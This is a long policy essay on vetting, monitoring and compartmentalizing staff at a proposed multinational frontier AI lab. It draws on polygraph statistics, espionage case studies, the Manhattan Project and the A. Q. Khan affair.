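Homeland Security News Wire welcomes American help with background checks as a way for foreign employees to keep working on frontier models. A check is clearly better for an engineer who would otherwise face a blanket ban. But if a multinational project hired an American company to develop its models, as Forethought proposes, the United States might have helped to choose the company's staff before the other members had any say.

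Allies may also notice that the memorandum elsewhere requires the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI that threatens US security or competitiveness, with no exception for allied countries. A Japanese engineer could reasonably ask whether the agency checking her finances might also want information about her former employer in Tokyo.

### The lab vets its own staff

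The lab could have a security office that answered only to its director. The office would interview candidates and their former colleagues, confirm degrees and jobs, and ask for financial records with the candidate's consent. It would then decide who got access and review those decisions over time.

Private AI companies already have to make their own decisions about staff access, since most of their employees do not hold government clearances. The EU secretariat also makes its own decision, but after a national investigation. NATO makes the heads of its bodies responsible for judging whether their staff remain eligible.

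A lab's own investigators could ask whether a candidate would refuse an improper request from their own government, a question that a home state has no reason to ask. But they would have to judge the answer mostly from the interview, because they could not demand police files or search an intelligence database. In some countries, a foreign body might even break the law by making enquiries about a citizen.

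The security office would also need safeguards against its own staff, who would probably come from national security services, since that is where people learn this work. A lab could assign two officers of different nationalities to each case and keep the most personal material sealed unless both agreed to open it.

### Two or more states must each approve

A lab could also require two clearances, one from the person's home state and one from another member. The second state would make its own enquiries, and either could refuse. The archived Canadian manual contains a limited precedent, under which a foreigner with a NATO clearance still needs a separate Canadian clearance to see Canada's own secrets. A British engineer in Canada who worked with both NATO and Canadian secrets would therefore need approval from two governments.

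The second check is useful only if it does not rest on the first. If Britain tells Canada that it knows nothing adverse about the engineer and Canada bases its decision on that, the engineer has two certificates from one investigation. Canada's check adds something when it uses different evidence, such as Canada's own police records or an intercepted message.

Each additional state that must approve candidates will also wrongly reject some suitable ones. If every state wrongly refused 5 per cent of suitable candidates, independently of the others, about 90 per cent would pass vetting by two states, but only 63 per cent would pass vetting by nine (0.95⁹). Each candidate would also have to wait for the slowest of the nine.

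### Nine authorities, each with a small chance of failure

Forethought's project would have nine founding members. Suppose that each vets its own nationals, and that over some period each authority has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised by an outside power or complicit in its own government's spying. The chance that at least one of the nine is bad is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁹ ≈ 0.17, or 17 per cent.

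Now suppose an independent second check halves the risk from each authority to 1 per cent. The figure falls to

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁹ ≈ 0.09, or 9 per cent.

The 2 per cent figure is invented. NATO had 26 members while Simm ran Estonia's system, so one known case is about 4 per cent. But a single case can't establish a rate, and others may have gone undetected.

The calculation also assumes that every authority has the same risk. If one of the nine had a 10 per cent chance of being bad and the others 2 per cent, the chance of at least one bad authority would be 23 per cent, so a lab would do well to use its second checks on the weakest authority first. The calculation also treats the risks as independent. If the same weakness tended to affect several authorities together, having at least one bad authority would be less likely, but having several at once would be more likely. Finally, it assumes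 that the second check works equally well everywhere, although the allied checks on Simm seem to have achieved nothing.

The 17 per cent is the chance that a member's assurance is unreliable in a way the other members can't see. Even if an authority is bad, the lab may have no spy, because the authority may never have a suitable person to send.

On these numbers, a single lead state would cut the risk from 17 per cent to 2. This is a good argument for Belfield's design when one spy could carry away the secret. But the 2 per cent covers only the risk that the lead state's authority is bad, in which case all the staff would be exposed at once. If the other members mainly fear that the lead state will take over the project, 2 per cent is not a sensible estimate of that risk.

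The number of bad vetting authorities needed to do harm also depends on what the lab is protecting. Under Forethought's scheme for splitting the weights, six of the nine founders would have to act together to unlock the model, but one authority's false assurance is enough to let in an engineer who can learn training know-how and take it home.

### When a member may be the adversary

A national clearance certifies that a person is loyal to the state that issues it. If that state might betray the other members, those members need to know whether its nationals would disobey it. The clearance suggests they would not.

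Under the EU criteria, investigators ask whether a candidate has associated with foreign intelligence services that may threaten the Union or its members, except through official duties. They also ask about pressure from abroad, for example through relatives. But investigators from the candidate's home state don't regard its own intelligence service as foreign. They might consider an engineer who had worked for that service for ten years an ideal candidate for clearance, while another member might strongly object to giving the engineer access to the model weights.

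The United States openly tried to apply a national loyalty test to international staff through its loyalty programme for Americans at the United Nations. In 1952 a Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury in New York questioned American UN employees about communism, and some refused to answer, citing their right against self-incrimination. About twenty lost their jobs. Secretary-General Trygve Lie had asked a commission of three jurists for advice, and they told him not to employ anyone he had reason to think was likely to engage in subversion against the United States, the host country.

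President Truman cited the jurists in an order of 9 January 1953 that set up a procedure for giving the Secretary-General information on Americans who worked for the UN or might be hired (Truman Library, *Executive Order 10422*). After an amendment that June, an International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board evaluated each person and gave an advisory opinion on whether there was reasonable doubt about their loyalty to the US government (Troutman, *Memorandum and Order*). The programme also covered other international organisations. The head of the organisation was formally free to ignore the opinion, but the United States then paid about a third of the UN's budget.

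In 1953 the UN Administrative Tribunal ruled for eleven of the dismissed Americans and ordered Dag Hammarskjöld, who had succeeded Lie, to reinstate some of them. He refused, so the tribunal awarded those employees compensation instead. Members of the US Congress objected to paying the awards, which totaled roughly $180,000. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it could refuse to pay, and in 1954 the court said it could not.

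UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency in Paris, had a similar dispute when its American director-general, Luther Evans, declined to renew the contracts of several Americans who would not answer the US loyalty board's questions or appear before it. The tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which heard UNESCO's staff cases, ruled in the employees' favor in 1955. It held that a director-general would endanger the independence of the whole staff by helping one member state carry out its policy toward its own citizens. The International Court upheld the tribunal's jurisdiction in 1956.

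American courts did more to end the programme. In 1984 a federal appeals court in Boston held in *Ozonoff v. Berzak* that the loyalty test violated the free speech rights of a doctor who wanted to work for the World Health Organization. The checks seem to have stopped after another federal case in 1986. According to PolicyRisk (2026), a website that summarises regulations, the board still exists in law.

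The United States had some reason for concern, because Soviet spies had worked in its government and on the atomic project. Even so, the programme was a poor way for the UN to judge whether its staff were independent. An employee who refused to answer might have been hiding a tie to Moscow or objecting to the question on principle, and the board could hold the refusal against them in either case. If a multinational AI lab relied on a similar board, it would risk losing some of the people most likely to resist an improper order from Washington.

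### Watching what staff do

A lab that can't trust every clearance can still monitor what people do with their access. It can log who opens the model weights, who copies large amounts of code and who reads files unrelated to their work. The logs don't depend on a home state's honesty, and they apply equally to American and Korean administrators.

No member should run this monitoring alone, because the people who read the logs learn which teams are doing the important work and what those teams are having trouble with, and that information is valuable to a state. A mixed team could review the logs, with a copy stored where the host can't alter it. The monitoring still wouldn't detect an engineer explaining a training method to an old colleague over dinner.

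NATO and the EU already require staff to have a need to know as well as a clearance. A lab could add limits that apply equally to all nationalities. For example, it could require two people from different member states to approve any copying of the weights, or prevent one country's nationals from filling a whole shift in the data centre. A member that wanted to take the weights would then have to corrupt another country's citizen too, or seize the building. These limits would slow the work down.

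### How members could use and abuse vetoes

Members could also have a veto over each other's candidates. A state with secret evidence against someone, such as a decrypted cable, could then block the person without revealing its source. But the candidate's government would learn from the veto that another member knew something about the candidate. A careful intelligence service might prefer to let the spy in and watch them, without telling the other members.

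Vetoes are easy to abuse if states don't have to give reasons. A member could hold up an engineer's appointment to win a trade dispute, or keep refusing a rival's strongest candidates until the rival offered a weaker one. A veto over current staff could do even more damage, as it did when Iran removed experienced IAEA inspectors.

Governments might hesitate to refuse other members' candidates because they can expect those members to refuse theirs in return. A country with 1,500 people in the lab would have far more to lose from a round of retaliation than one with thirty, so the small country could threaten to start one at less risk to itself. But large members have other ways to punish small ones, and might use them.

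A lab could give each member three vetoes a year, usable only before a candidate starts work and within a month of receiving the name. Nine members could then block at most 27 people a year. To remove someone already in post, a member would have to show its evidence to a small panel from several countries, excluding itself and the employee's home state. Some states would refuse to show intelligence even to that panel. In those cases, the lab could move the employee to less sensitive work for a few weeks while it made its own enquiries, and restore access if it found nothing.

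The founding treaty should include these rules and the limits on copying weights. Otherwise, under voting rules like Forethought's, the United States could change them on its own.

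## How well vetting finds spies

However the members divide up the vetting, they need to know how many spies it is likely to catch. An investigator can check what a candidate has already done, but it is much harder to predict whether a debt, a grievance or a new friend will turn a loyal recruit into a spy after four years in the job.

### What investigators examine

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, describes what a US government clearance involves. Investigators look into finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment, past jobs and social media. They take fingerprints and may require a polygraph. For the highest clearances, they also interview the candidate and acquaintances such as neighbours and former colleagues. Lying to investigators can be a crime. The usual commercial check covers only criminal records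 and past employment, so it would miss a large gambling debt or a close friend in a foreign intelligence service.

Officials then compare the findings with 13 published guidelines. Debts matter because they can make a bribe tempting, but they don't show that someone is a spy. Officials have to weigh everything in the file together, and two officials could reasonably reach different decisions on the same person.

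Continuous checking means looking for changes after hiring, such as an arrest, a sudden debt or unexplained travel. Gekker and colleagues recommend repeating the checks periodically and whenever an employee gets access to more sensitive material. Some checks can run automatically against court and credit records, but others depend on what employees report about themselves. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at the US Pacific Command in Hawaii, had a top secret clearance and had to disclose his contacts with foreigners. In 2011 he met a Chinese graduate student, began an affair with her and gave her classified information. Herbig (2017) reports in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* that he listed her on his disclosure forms under a man's name.

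### The polygraph and the base rate

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. It is the only part of vetting with well-studied error rates, and even those come mostly from mock crimes in laboratories. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed 57 studies and concluded that when examiners ask about a specific event, the test separates lies from truth well above chance but far from perfectly. Screening is harder because the questions are vague. An honest employee asked whether they have ever revealed secrets may worry about a careless remark at a party.

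The committee then worked through an example with 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a random spy would look more deceptive on the test than a random loyal employee nine times out of ten. The committee thought real screening would be less accurate. An agency can set a low threshold, so that mildly suspicious charts count as failures, or a high one. The table shows the committee's results and applies the same error rates to an invented AI lab with 2,000 staff and 4 insiders.

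| Population and threshold | Spies caught | Spies missed | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged per spy caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 staff, low threshold | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | about 200 |
| 10,000 staff, high threshold | 2 | 8 | 39 | about 20 |
| 2,000 staff, low threshold | 3.2 | 0.8 | 319 | about 100 |
| 2,000 staff, high threshold | 0.8 | 3.2 | 8 | about 10 |

The figures for the lab are averages, which is why they include fractions of a spy. If b is the share of insiders among the staff, s the share of insiders the test catches and f the share of innocent people it flags, the last column is

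f(1 − b) / (sb).

At the low threshold, s is 0.8 and f is about 0.16. With b at 0.002, the formula gives about 100 innocent people flagged for each insider caught. This ratio is lower than at the committee's agency only because insiders are twice as common at the lab. If the lab had 1 insider instead of 4, the ratio would be about 400.

The low threshold would put 16 per cent of the lab's staff under suspicion, and 99 in 100 of them would be innocent. Clearing them would take about 14 investigator-years if each case took two weeks. The high threshold is much more manageable, but the lab would probably miss at least three of its four insiders and might trust those it missed more because they had passed.

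Doctors face the same problem when they screen for a rare disease, and they usually follow a positive result with a better test. The committee found no such follow-up test for the polygraph. Repeating the polygraph would probably help less than the arithmetic suggests, because someone who was nervous the first time is likely to be nervous again.

Trained spies may also beat the polygraph. Herbig describes how Cuban intelligence gave practice polygraphs to two American recruits, Marta Velazquez and Ana Montes, in 1985. Montes became the top Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for about 17 years. Some innocent people may also be more likely to fail than others. The committee cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups can show the same responses as liars. In an international lab, staff from whichever country the others distrusted most could therefore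 face more false alarms.

The committee thought polygraphs could deter some spies and draw out confessions, because people believe they work. But it judged them too inaccurate for the US Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, to rely on for screening employees. In October 2006 the department stopped using polygraphs for screening unless it had a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

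The same formula applies to a credit check, an interview or a full background investigation. Nobody seems to have published reliable values of s and f for these methods, so a lab that used them instead of a polygraph would not know how many spies it was missing.

### What convicted American spies had in common

The best data on people who got through vetting come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a US defence department body that studied spies for more than 30 years. Herbig's report for PERSEREC covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015, including a few who were never convicted, for example because they defected or died first. PERSEREC closed in October 2024, according to the Office of People Analytics' *Personnel Security*, and Herbig's report appears to be the last full edition of the series.

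About two thirds of the 209 spies (138) held a clearance when they began spying, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. The share with a clearance fell from 75 per cent among those who began before 1980 to 55 per cent among those who began after 1989. Many of the uncleared spies used an accomplice who had access. Ten relied on their memories of secrets from earlier jobs, which is also the easiest way to steal knowledge of how to train AI models.

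These figures show that a clearance is weak evidence of innocence when other facts already suggest that someone is a spy. They don't mean that vetting fails two thirds of the time. Millions of Americans have held clearances and very few are known to have spied, and vetting may also have turned away some people who would have spied.

Whether these people were already spies when they were hired matters a great deal. Herbig counts 120 volunteers and 87 recruits, of whom foreign intelligence services recruited 57 and family or friends 30, but these figures don't show whether each person already had the job. Their ages are a rough guide. Of the 67 who began spying after 1989, 56 were at least 30, including 34 who were at least 40, so most had probably been working for years.

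*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a later PERSEREC study, examined 83 people convicted of taking material from the US defence department. Jaros and colleagues drew on earlier work to argue that people rarely join an organisation intending to harm it. If most insiders do turn after hiring, even a perfect entry check would miss most of them.

Cuba's best agents are the main exception. Velazquez and Montes trained in Cuba before starting their government careers, and Cuban intelligence told Kendall Myers, another recruit, to look for a job with access to secrets. Victor Rocha, a former US ambassador to Bolivia, spied for Cuba for more than four decades and went to prison in 2024. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Cuba recruited him before graduate school. An intelligence service willing to wait can recruit students with clean records, who would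 be the hardest people for an AI lab's investigators to catch.

Motives have changed over time. Many people had more than one, so Herbig counted motives as well as people. Among all the motives recorded:

| Motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 41% | 45% | 28% |
| Divided loyalties | 17% | 14% | 22% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 17% | 15% |
| Wanting to please someone | 6% | 9% | 16% |
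| Recognition | 2% | 5% | 13% |
| Thrills | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| Coercion | 7% | 2% | 2% |

Checking bank statements for unexplained wealth would have missed many spies in the latest period. Of the 50 whose payment is known, 34 received nothing, some because the FBI caught them before they were paid and others because they weren't spying for money.

The figures for coercion are surprisingly low, given how heavily the argument for nationality rules relies on threats to relatives. Nobody who began spying after 1979 had coercion as a sole or main motive. That is some evidence that governments overestimate the danger, but it comes from American citizens, many of whom had no family within a hostile state's reach. A multinational lab would employ far more people whose families are within reach.

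Foreign ties were common among recent spies. Of the 67 who began spying after 1989, 23 were naturalised citizens, 31 had relatives abroad and 39 had foreign business or professional contacts. To judge the risk, a lab would need to know how common such ties were among loyal employees with similar jobs, but Herbig's tables don't make that comparison. Nearly everyone in an international lab would have foreign contacts, so asking about them would flag almost the whole staff.

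### What a sample of caught spies can't show

Herbig acknowledges that the sample leaves out undiscovered spies. This affects even the report's most encouraging finding, that the share who spied for five years or more fell from 37 per cent in the first group to 18 per cent in the last. Someone who began in 2012 and was still spying undetected in 2015 could not appear in the data. Rocha's case became public only after the report. The fall may be real, but late discoveries could reverse some of it.

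The sample also mixes different offences. Prosecutors have become more willing to bring cases over leaks, export violations and acting as an unregistered foreign agent, so part of the change over time reflects charging decisions. Most of the evidence concerns spying on government. In a count by the Cato Institute (2021), the US government was the victim in 83 per cent of espionage cases and American companies in 16 per cent. The share for companies may be low partly because they have reasons to handle a theft quietly.

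Jaros and colleagues found warning signs in 65 of their 83 cases, or 78 per cent. Nearly a quarter of the 83 had told someone outside the plot what they were doing, and in 32 cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. But the study has no comparison group of loyal employees. If 20 per cent of honest staff at the invented lab showed similar signs during a bad year, a manager who reported everyone who showed them would report about 3 of the 4 insiders and 399 innocent colleagues, which is worse than the polygraph. Telling a colleague about the theft is a much better signal than looking unhappy after a demotion, because few honest people would say they were stealing.

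In the study, the personal problems least often on record before arrest included sexual behaviour, money trouble, drink and drugs. Foreign ties, dishonesty and careless handling of protected information were more common. Vetting may already have kept out applicants with serious debts or addictions, and public sources often miss such problems, so the result doesn't prove that asking about them is useless. Still, it gives a lab reason to doubt that asking engineers about their sex lives is worth the offence it would cause.

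### Two cases at AI companies

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. The material included custom hardware designs and software for advanced AI training, according to Gekker and colleagues.

According to the 2024 indictment, Google hired Ding in 2019 and he began copying files in May 2022. He pasted them into a notes application on his work laptop, turned them into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He also took roles with Chinese start-ups without telling Google. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be at work.

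Given those dates, an investigation in 2019 would probably have found nothing to disqualify him except his ties to China, and many honest engineers have similar ties. Continuous checks could have caught him in several ways. Google could have required staff to declare outside jobs, though he might have lied. Comparing the location of his laptop with that of his badge would have exposed the trick at the office. An alert on large uploads to personal accounts could have worked in 2022. Google did question him about an upload in late 2023, but by then he had been copying files on and off for more than a year.

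The OpenAI engineer charged in October 2026 over the hidden recorder pleaded not guilty on 6 November to illegally intercepting communications, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. Mint reports that investigators allegedly found similar components at his home and photographs that appeared to show him scouting other rooms.

A court filing described by The Indian Express alleges that he used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was also allegedly in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. Even if both allegations are true, they don't establish that he acted for the Saudi government.

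Assuming the allegations are true, a background investigation could have found the engineer's contact with the royal only if it began before he was hired. A rule that staff must report approaches from people in foreign governments or their relatives might have revealed it later, if he had complied. The searches look more promising as a warning sign, because an engineer seldom needs to know who will attend a minister's meeting. Regular sweeps of sensitive rooms could find a recorder no matter who planted it, without anyone having to judge an employee's character.

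### What false suspicion costs

Each extra check also raises the chance of accusing an innocent person. The National Research Council warned that an agency using a sensitive test might have to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees to improve its chance of catching one spy. The agency could also lose employees who leave because they fear failing the test.

The United States withdrew the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's security clearance in 1950. When he tried to leave for China that summer, customs officers seized his papers and mistook some logarithm tables for secret code. His case shows how suspicion can lead officials to treat harmless material as further evidence. For an AI lab, wrongly driving someone out would do the most harm if that person had just finished a large training run.

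The US Justice Department's China Initiative caught spies, including Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer whom a jury convicted in 2021 after he tried to obtain aircraft engine technology. But many of its cases against academics concerned what they had written on grant and disclosure forms. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later, after learning that the government had not required him to disclose the ties in question. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in September 2021, but by then he had lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest.

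In late 2021 *MIT Technology Review* found that only about a quarter of the people and institutions charged under the programme had been convicted, and that nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage. The conviction rate is low partly because some defendants were in China and never faced trial, so it does not show how many people were falsely accused. The cases of Chen and Hu are better evidence of the harm. They also help explain why most scientists of Chinese descent surveyed near the end of the programme felt unsafe as researchers, although almost none had faced charges.

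A lab could limit the damage by treating a failed check only as a reason to ask questions. The employee would keep their pay, hear the concern as far as secrecy allowed, and get a decision within a fixed time. Some employees would still leave, especially if colleagues found out. This would also warn real spies, so the lab might sometimes have to investigate quietly before raising the concern.

### What researchers recommend for AI labs

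Gekker and colleagues suggest two ways to bring government vetting into private AI labs. Governments could extend formal clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs, or investigate those people for a few specific risks, such as links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. The second option would be quicker to set up and less intrusive. Either way, they want checks to continue after hiring and access to be limited by need as well as by clearance. They warn that excessive security can slow research and put off talented applicants.

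The support for this is mostly expert opinion. The researchers interviewed specialists, held a workshop with 14 participants and asked seven more people how hard each measure would be to carry out. Enhanced background checks came tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not make the top ten for importance. Individual specialists then wrote the detailed proposals. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI labs. The paper discloses this and lists the recommendations that match Irregular's business, which do not include background checks.

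The paper's examples support some checks better than others. It cites North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get remote technology jobs in the United States. Careful identity checks and an in-person meeting could stop many such operatives with little inconvenience to honest applicants. The paper also cites Ding's conviction in the Google case, but doesn't show that a clearance investigation would have stopped him.

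The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a more ambitious project. The task force has more than 50 participants, including people from AI labs, and one of its working groups covers personnel. It is drafting a standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. The task force says that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that, on the present path, AI research will probably be automated before labs reach that level. These judgments come from people who want stronger security, and the standard is too new to have produced results.

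The task force wants US labs to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. That may be enough time to install locks and network equipment, but probably not to complete background investigations, which take months. A lab that wanted this option would have to vet its key staff well in advance. The members of a multinational lab would also have to agree beforehand on whose investigators to use.

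AI companies are hiring former intelligence officers without waiting for a standard, mostly for $200,000 to $500,000 a year, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at the chip-equipment maker ASML, told Reuters that about 90 per cent of the companies he knows ignore the risk of a spy targeting an executive. His figure is a guess, but the risk also applies to a multinational lab, whose director would know more of its plans than most engineers and could overrule the security office.

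A lab could also gather better evidence by testing its own checks. It could ask a few trusted employees to copy marked dummy files, or have a fake recruiter approach employees who had agreed to such tests, and record what its systems and staff noticed. Within months, this would give a rough value of s for its continuous checks, and the false alarms during the tests would give a value of f. The tests would provide little evidence about vetting before hiring, because nobody can simulate a recruit who turns disloyal four years later.

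## Limiting what each employee can learn

Even careful vetting will probably clear a few people it shouldn't. Dividing information into compartments limits how much such people can take, without anyone having to identify them.

To limit what each employee can learn, the security office lists the lab's secrets and groups together those that the same people use. For each group, it names the staff who need access and refuses everyone else. Software logs who opens each file. The office has to revise the lists whenever a project changes or someone moves to another team, because otherwise people keep access they no longer need.

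Suppose that each of a lab's 3,000 employees has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy, independently of the others. If k people can read a secret, the chance that at least one of them is a spy is

1 − 0.999ᵏ.

The chance that at least one person with access is a spy is 95 per cent if all 3,000 employees have access and about 5 per cent if only 50 do. But a lab with six compartments of 50 different people each would still have a 26 per cent chance of a spy in at least one of them. Compartments therefore make it unlikely that one person takes everything, but partial leaks remain fairly common. The real figures for compartments would be higher, because a foreign intelligence service would try hardest to recruit the people with access.

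### Groves's compartments and Oppenheimer's meetings

General Groves applied this principle to almost everything in the Manhattan Project. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes rules that limited employees to the secret information their jobs required. They worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. Officials broke up plant blueprints before handing them out and split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. They gave workers at one uranium plant a plausible but false account of what it made.

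When two laboratories needed to share results, Groves wanted a written agreement. In June 1943 he settled one with Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. It allowed Chicago and Los Alamos to exchange data only if this would help the work at both. It named the people who could take part and ruled out some subjects, including production reactors and the timetable. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

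Oppenheimer won much looser rules inside Los Alamos. He accepted tight controls on outside contact in return for free discussion within the laboratory. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, staff could see a secret document if it would help them work more effectively. The library kept a list of who had access to what, but nobody regulated conversation. Oppenheimer also started a weekly technical meeting, the colloquium. Groves complained that it covered too much of the overall project, and they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians.

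Groves banned talk at these meetings of production schedules and of engineering details at the other sites, even though Los Alamos needed this information. Ben Diven, a physicist at Los Alamos, therefore slightly overstates their openness when he recalls in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Innovation Through Teamwork* that everything could be discussed. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) makes the opposite error. It says Los Alamos scientists could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues, which is closer to how the rest of the project worked.

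### Speed, errors and leaks

Groves believed that compartments sped up work as well as protecting secrets, because people stuck to their own jobs. Many of the scientists disagreed. Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartments had delayed the discovery that the project could make enough light uranium for bombs, and that the country could have had it 18 months earlier, but he was one of the policy's fiercest critics and could only guess at the delay. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month because he found the security policy so depressing. James Franck conceded in September 1945 that the army had needed to be strict, but thought the policy had wasted talent and time.

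Richard Feynman recalled supervising young soldiers at Los Alamos who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them the purpose, they finished nine in three months. They had also started to run several problems at once, so motivation can't explain the whole improvement, but Feynman thought they invented better methods because they understood the work.

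Feynman visited the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where staff were storing uranium solution without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. The army had kept this from them to protect the secret of the bomb. The best argument against strictly limiting what each employee knows is that people can't watch for a danger they haven't been told about.

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both spied at Los Alamos, where open discussions probably taught them things beyond their own tasks. But both worked on the implosion design, so they would have known much of the most important information even under strict compartmentalization. Soviet agents also obtained information from the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories. The army's investigators found about a hundred cases of espionage across the project, and one man dismissed from the Chicago laboratory had secret material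 in his baggage.

The compromise at Los Alamos seems about right for a hard research problem. A few hundred scientists who could correct each other's mistakes talked fairly freely, while tens of thousands of plant workers, who could contribute little to the bomb's design, learned almost nothing about it. But in return for this openness, Oppenheimer accepted fences, censored mail and severe limits on travel. An AI lab could hardly impose those on engineers who have other offers. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a start-up rather than move to rural North Dakota.

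Compartments can also hide work from partners. British officials who came to the United States in late 1942 found that the Americans used the policy as an excuse to withhold information from them. A large member state of a multinational AI lab could do the same by creating a compartment and deciding that only its own nationals needed access. Groves also kept the project secret from most of Congress, but when it needed more money in 1944, his superiors briefed a few leaders of both parties. An AI lab could give every member state a list of its compartments, showing how many people of each nationality are in each one, and let a few inspectors from different states enter any of them.

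### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge drawings

In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist with a doctorate from Leuven, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm called FDO. The firm did research for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up to enrich uranium. Urenco's centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that can fuel a reactor or, at higher concentrations, a bomb.

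Accounts of what Khan was officially allowed to see conflict, even within the British government's file on the affair. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of that file on a non-proliferation history website, reports conflicting passages. In one, Khan was cleared only to "restricted" and worked on secret Urenco documents because of a misunderstanding. In another, he was cleared to secret, and a security officer had to retire for not telling the three governments' joint committee, which had to approve anyone from a fourth country. It is also unclear who vetted him. When the MP Tam Dalyell raised the affair in Parliament in December 1979, he noted that Khan had never worked for Urenco directly and asked whether FDO or the Dutch security service had vetted him (Hansard (1979)).

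Khan saw a great deal either way. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge that the plant at Almelo was going to build. He also spent several days in a part of the site called the "brain box", and colleagues saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area. According to De Klerk's *The death of Frits Veerman* (2021), Khan roamed the plant despite his low clearance, helping staff with their problems. FDO also let him take documents home, where his wife helped translate them.

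These failures had more to do with compartmentalization than with clearance. Officials assumed that anyone with the right clearance could see centrifuge designs, and no one seems to have asked whether Khan needed the whole German document. Groves's staff would probably have split it among several translators. Khan's helpfulness was harder to guard against, because an engineer trying to fix a fault will naturally explain the machine to a friendly metallurgist who might know the answer.

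Frits Veerman, a photographer who shared an office with Khan, saw highly classified drawings at Khan's home in mid-1975. Khan asked him to photograph them before they went back to the plant, and Veerman refused. He reported this to his superiors at FDO, who told him to keep quiet. Khan left for Pakistan late that year and then wrote to Veerman with technical questions. When Veerman showed his superiors one of the letters, they told him to burn it. FDO dismissed him in 1978, and decades later the Dutch whistleblowers' authority concluded that his warnings were the likely reason. De Klerk thinks commercial interests largely explain why the firm ignored him.

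FDO took Khan off centrifuge work in 1975, so someone in the Netherlands had noticed a problem. But according to Dalyell, the Dutch did not tell Britain and West Germany about the breach for four years. He argued that an earlier warning might have helped British officials understand why Pakistan wanted to buy high-frequency inverters, which drive centrifuge motors. Pakistan also bought 6,200 steel tubes, and Khan visited the factory that made them. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975, said thirty years later that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that it could watch him. If he remembered correctly, some officials saw the danger and chose to wait without telling Urenco's other partners.

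Dutch investigators never established exactly what Khan took. In the version of their report that the government published in 1980, they said they could not prove he had deliberately passed on secrets, though it was plausible that Pakistan had gained from him (Kernenergie in Nederland, *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*). In the secret 1979 version, according to the Dutch radio programme Argos (2005), they concluded that Khan had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges. A log of who had opened each document would have helped them narrow down what he had taken. Khan went on to run Pakistan's enrichment programme, which supplied the uranium for its 1998 nuclear tests, and he sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

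Nothing in the British file suggests that Khan came to FDO in 1972 intending to steal anything. After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister offering to help. A background check when he was hired might therefore have found nothing wrong, and only limits on what he could see would have reduced the harm.

### Using a centrifuge without knowing how to make one

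Urenco's governments later found a way to share centrifuges without sharing their design. In the early 2000s the French company Areva wanted to replace its old enrichment plant with one that used centrifuges. Urenco moved its know-how into a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), and sold Areva a half share in the firm. The European Commission (2004) noted that ETC would only research, design and make centrifuges, while Urenco and Areva went on competing to sell enriched uranium.

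The four governments agreed the security rules at Cardiff in 2005. Under the UK government's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), owning part of ETC gives a company no right to its secrets, although Urenco and Areva can buy as many centrifuges as they need. To see information classified confidential or above, staff need both a clearance and a reason to see it. A citizen of any country outside the four needs the unanimous consent of a committee of the four governments. Each country must promptly report any loss of secrets to the others, investigate it and tell them what it has corrected. If such rules had been in force and obeyed in the 1970s, Khan would have needed Britain's and Germany's consent, and the four-year silence would have breached the treaty.

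The separation is not complete in practice. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, describe the plants as "black boxes" with a few grey areas, because safety regulators and the people who assemble the centrifuges on site must receive some design information. They still considered the protections relatively robust.

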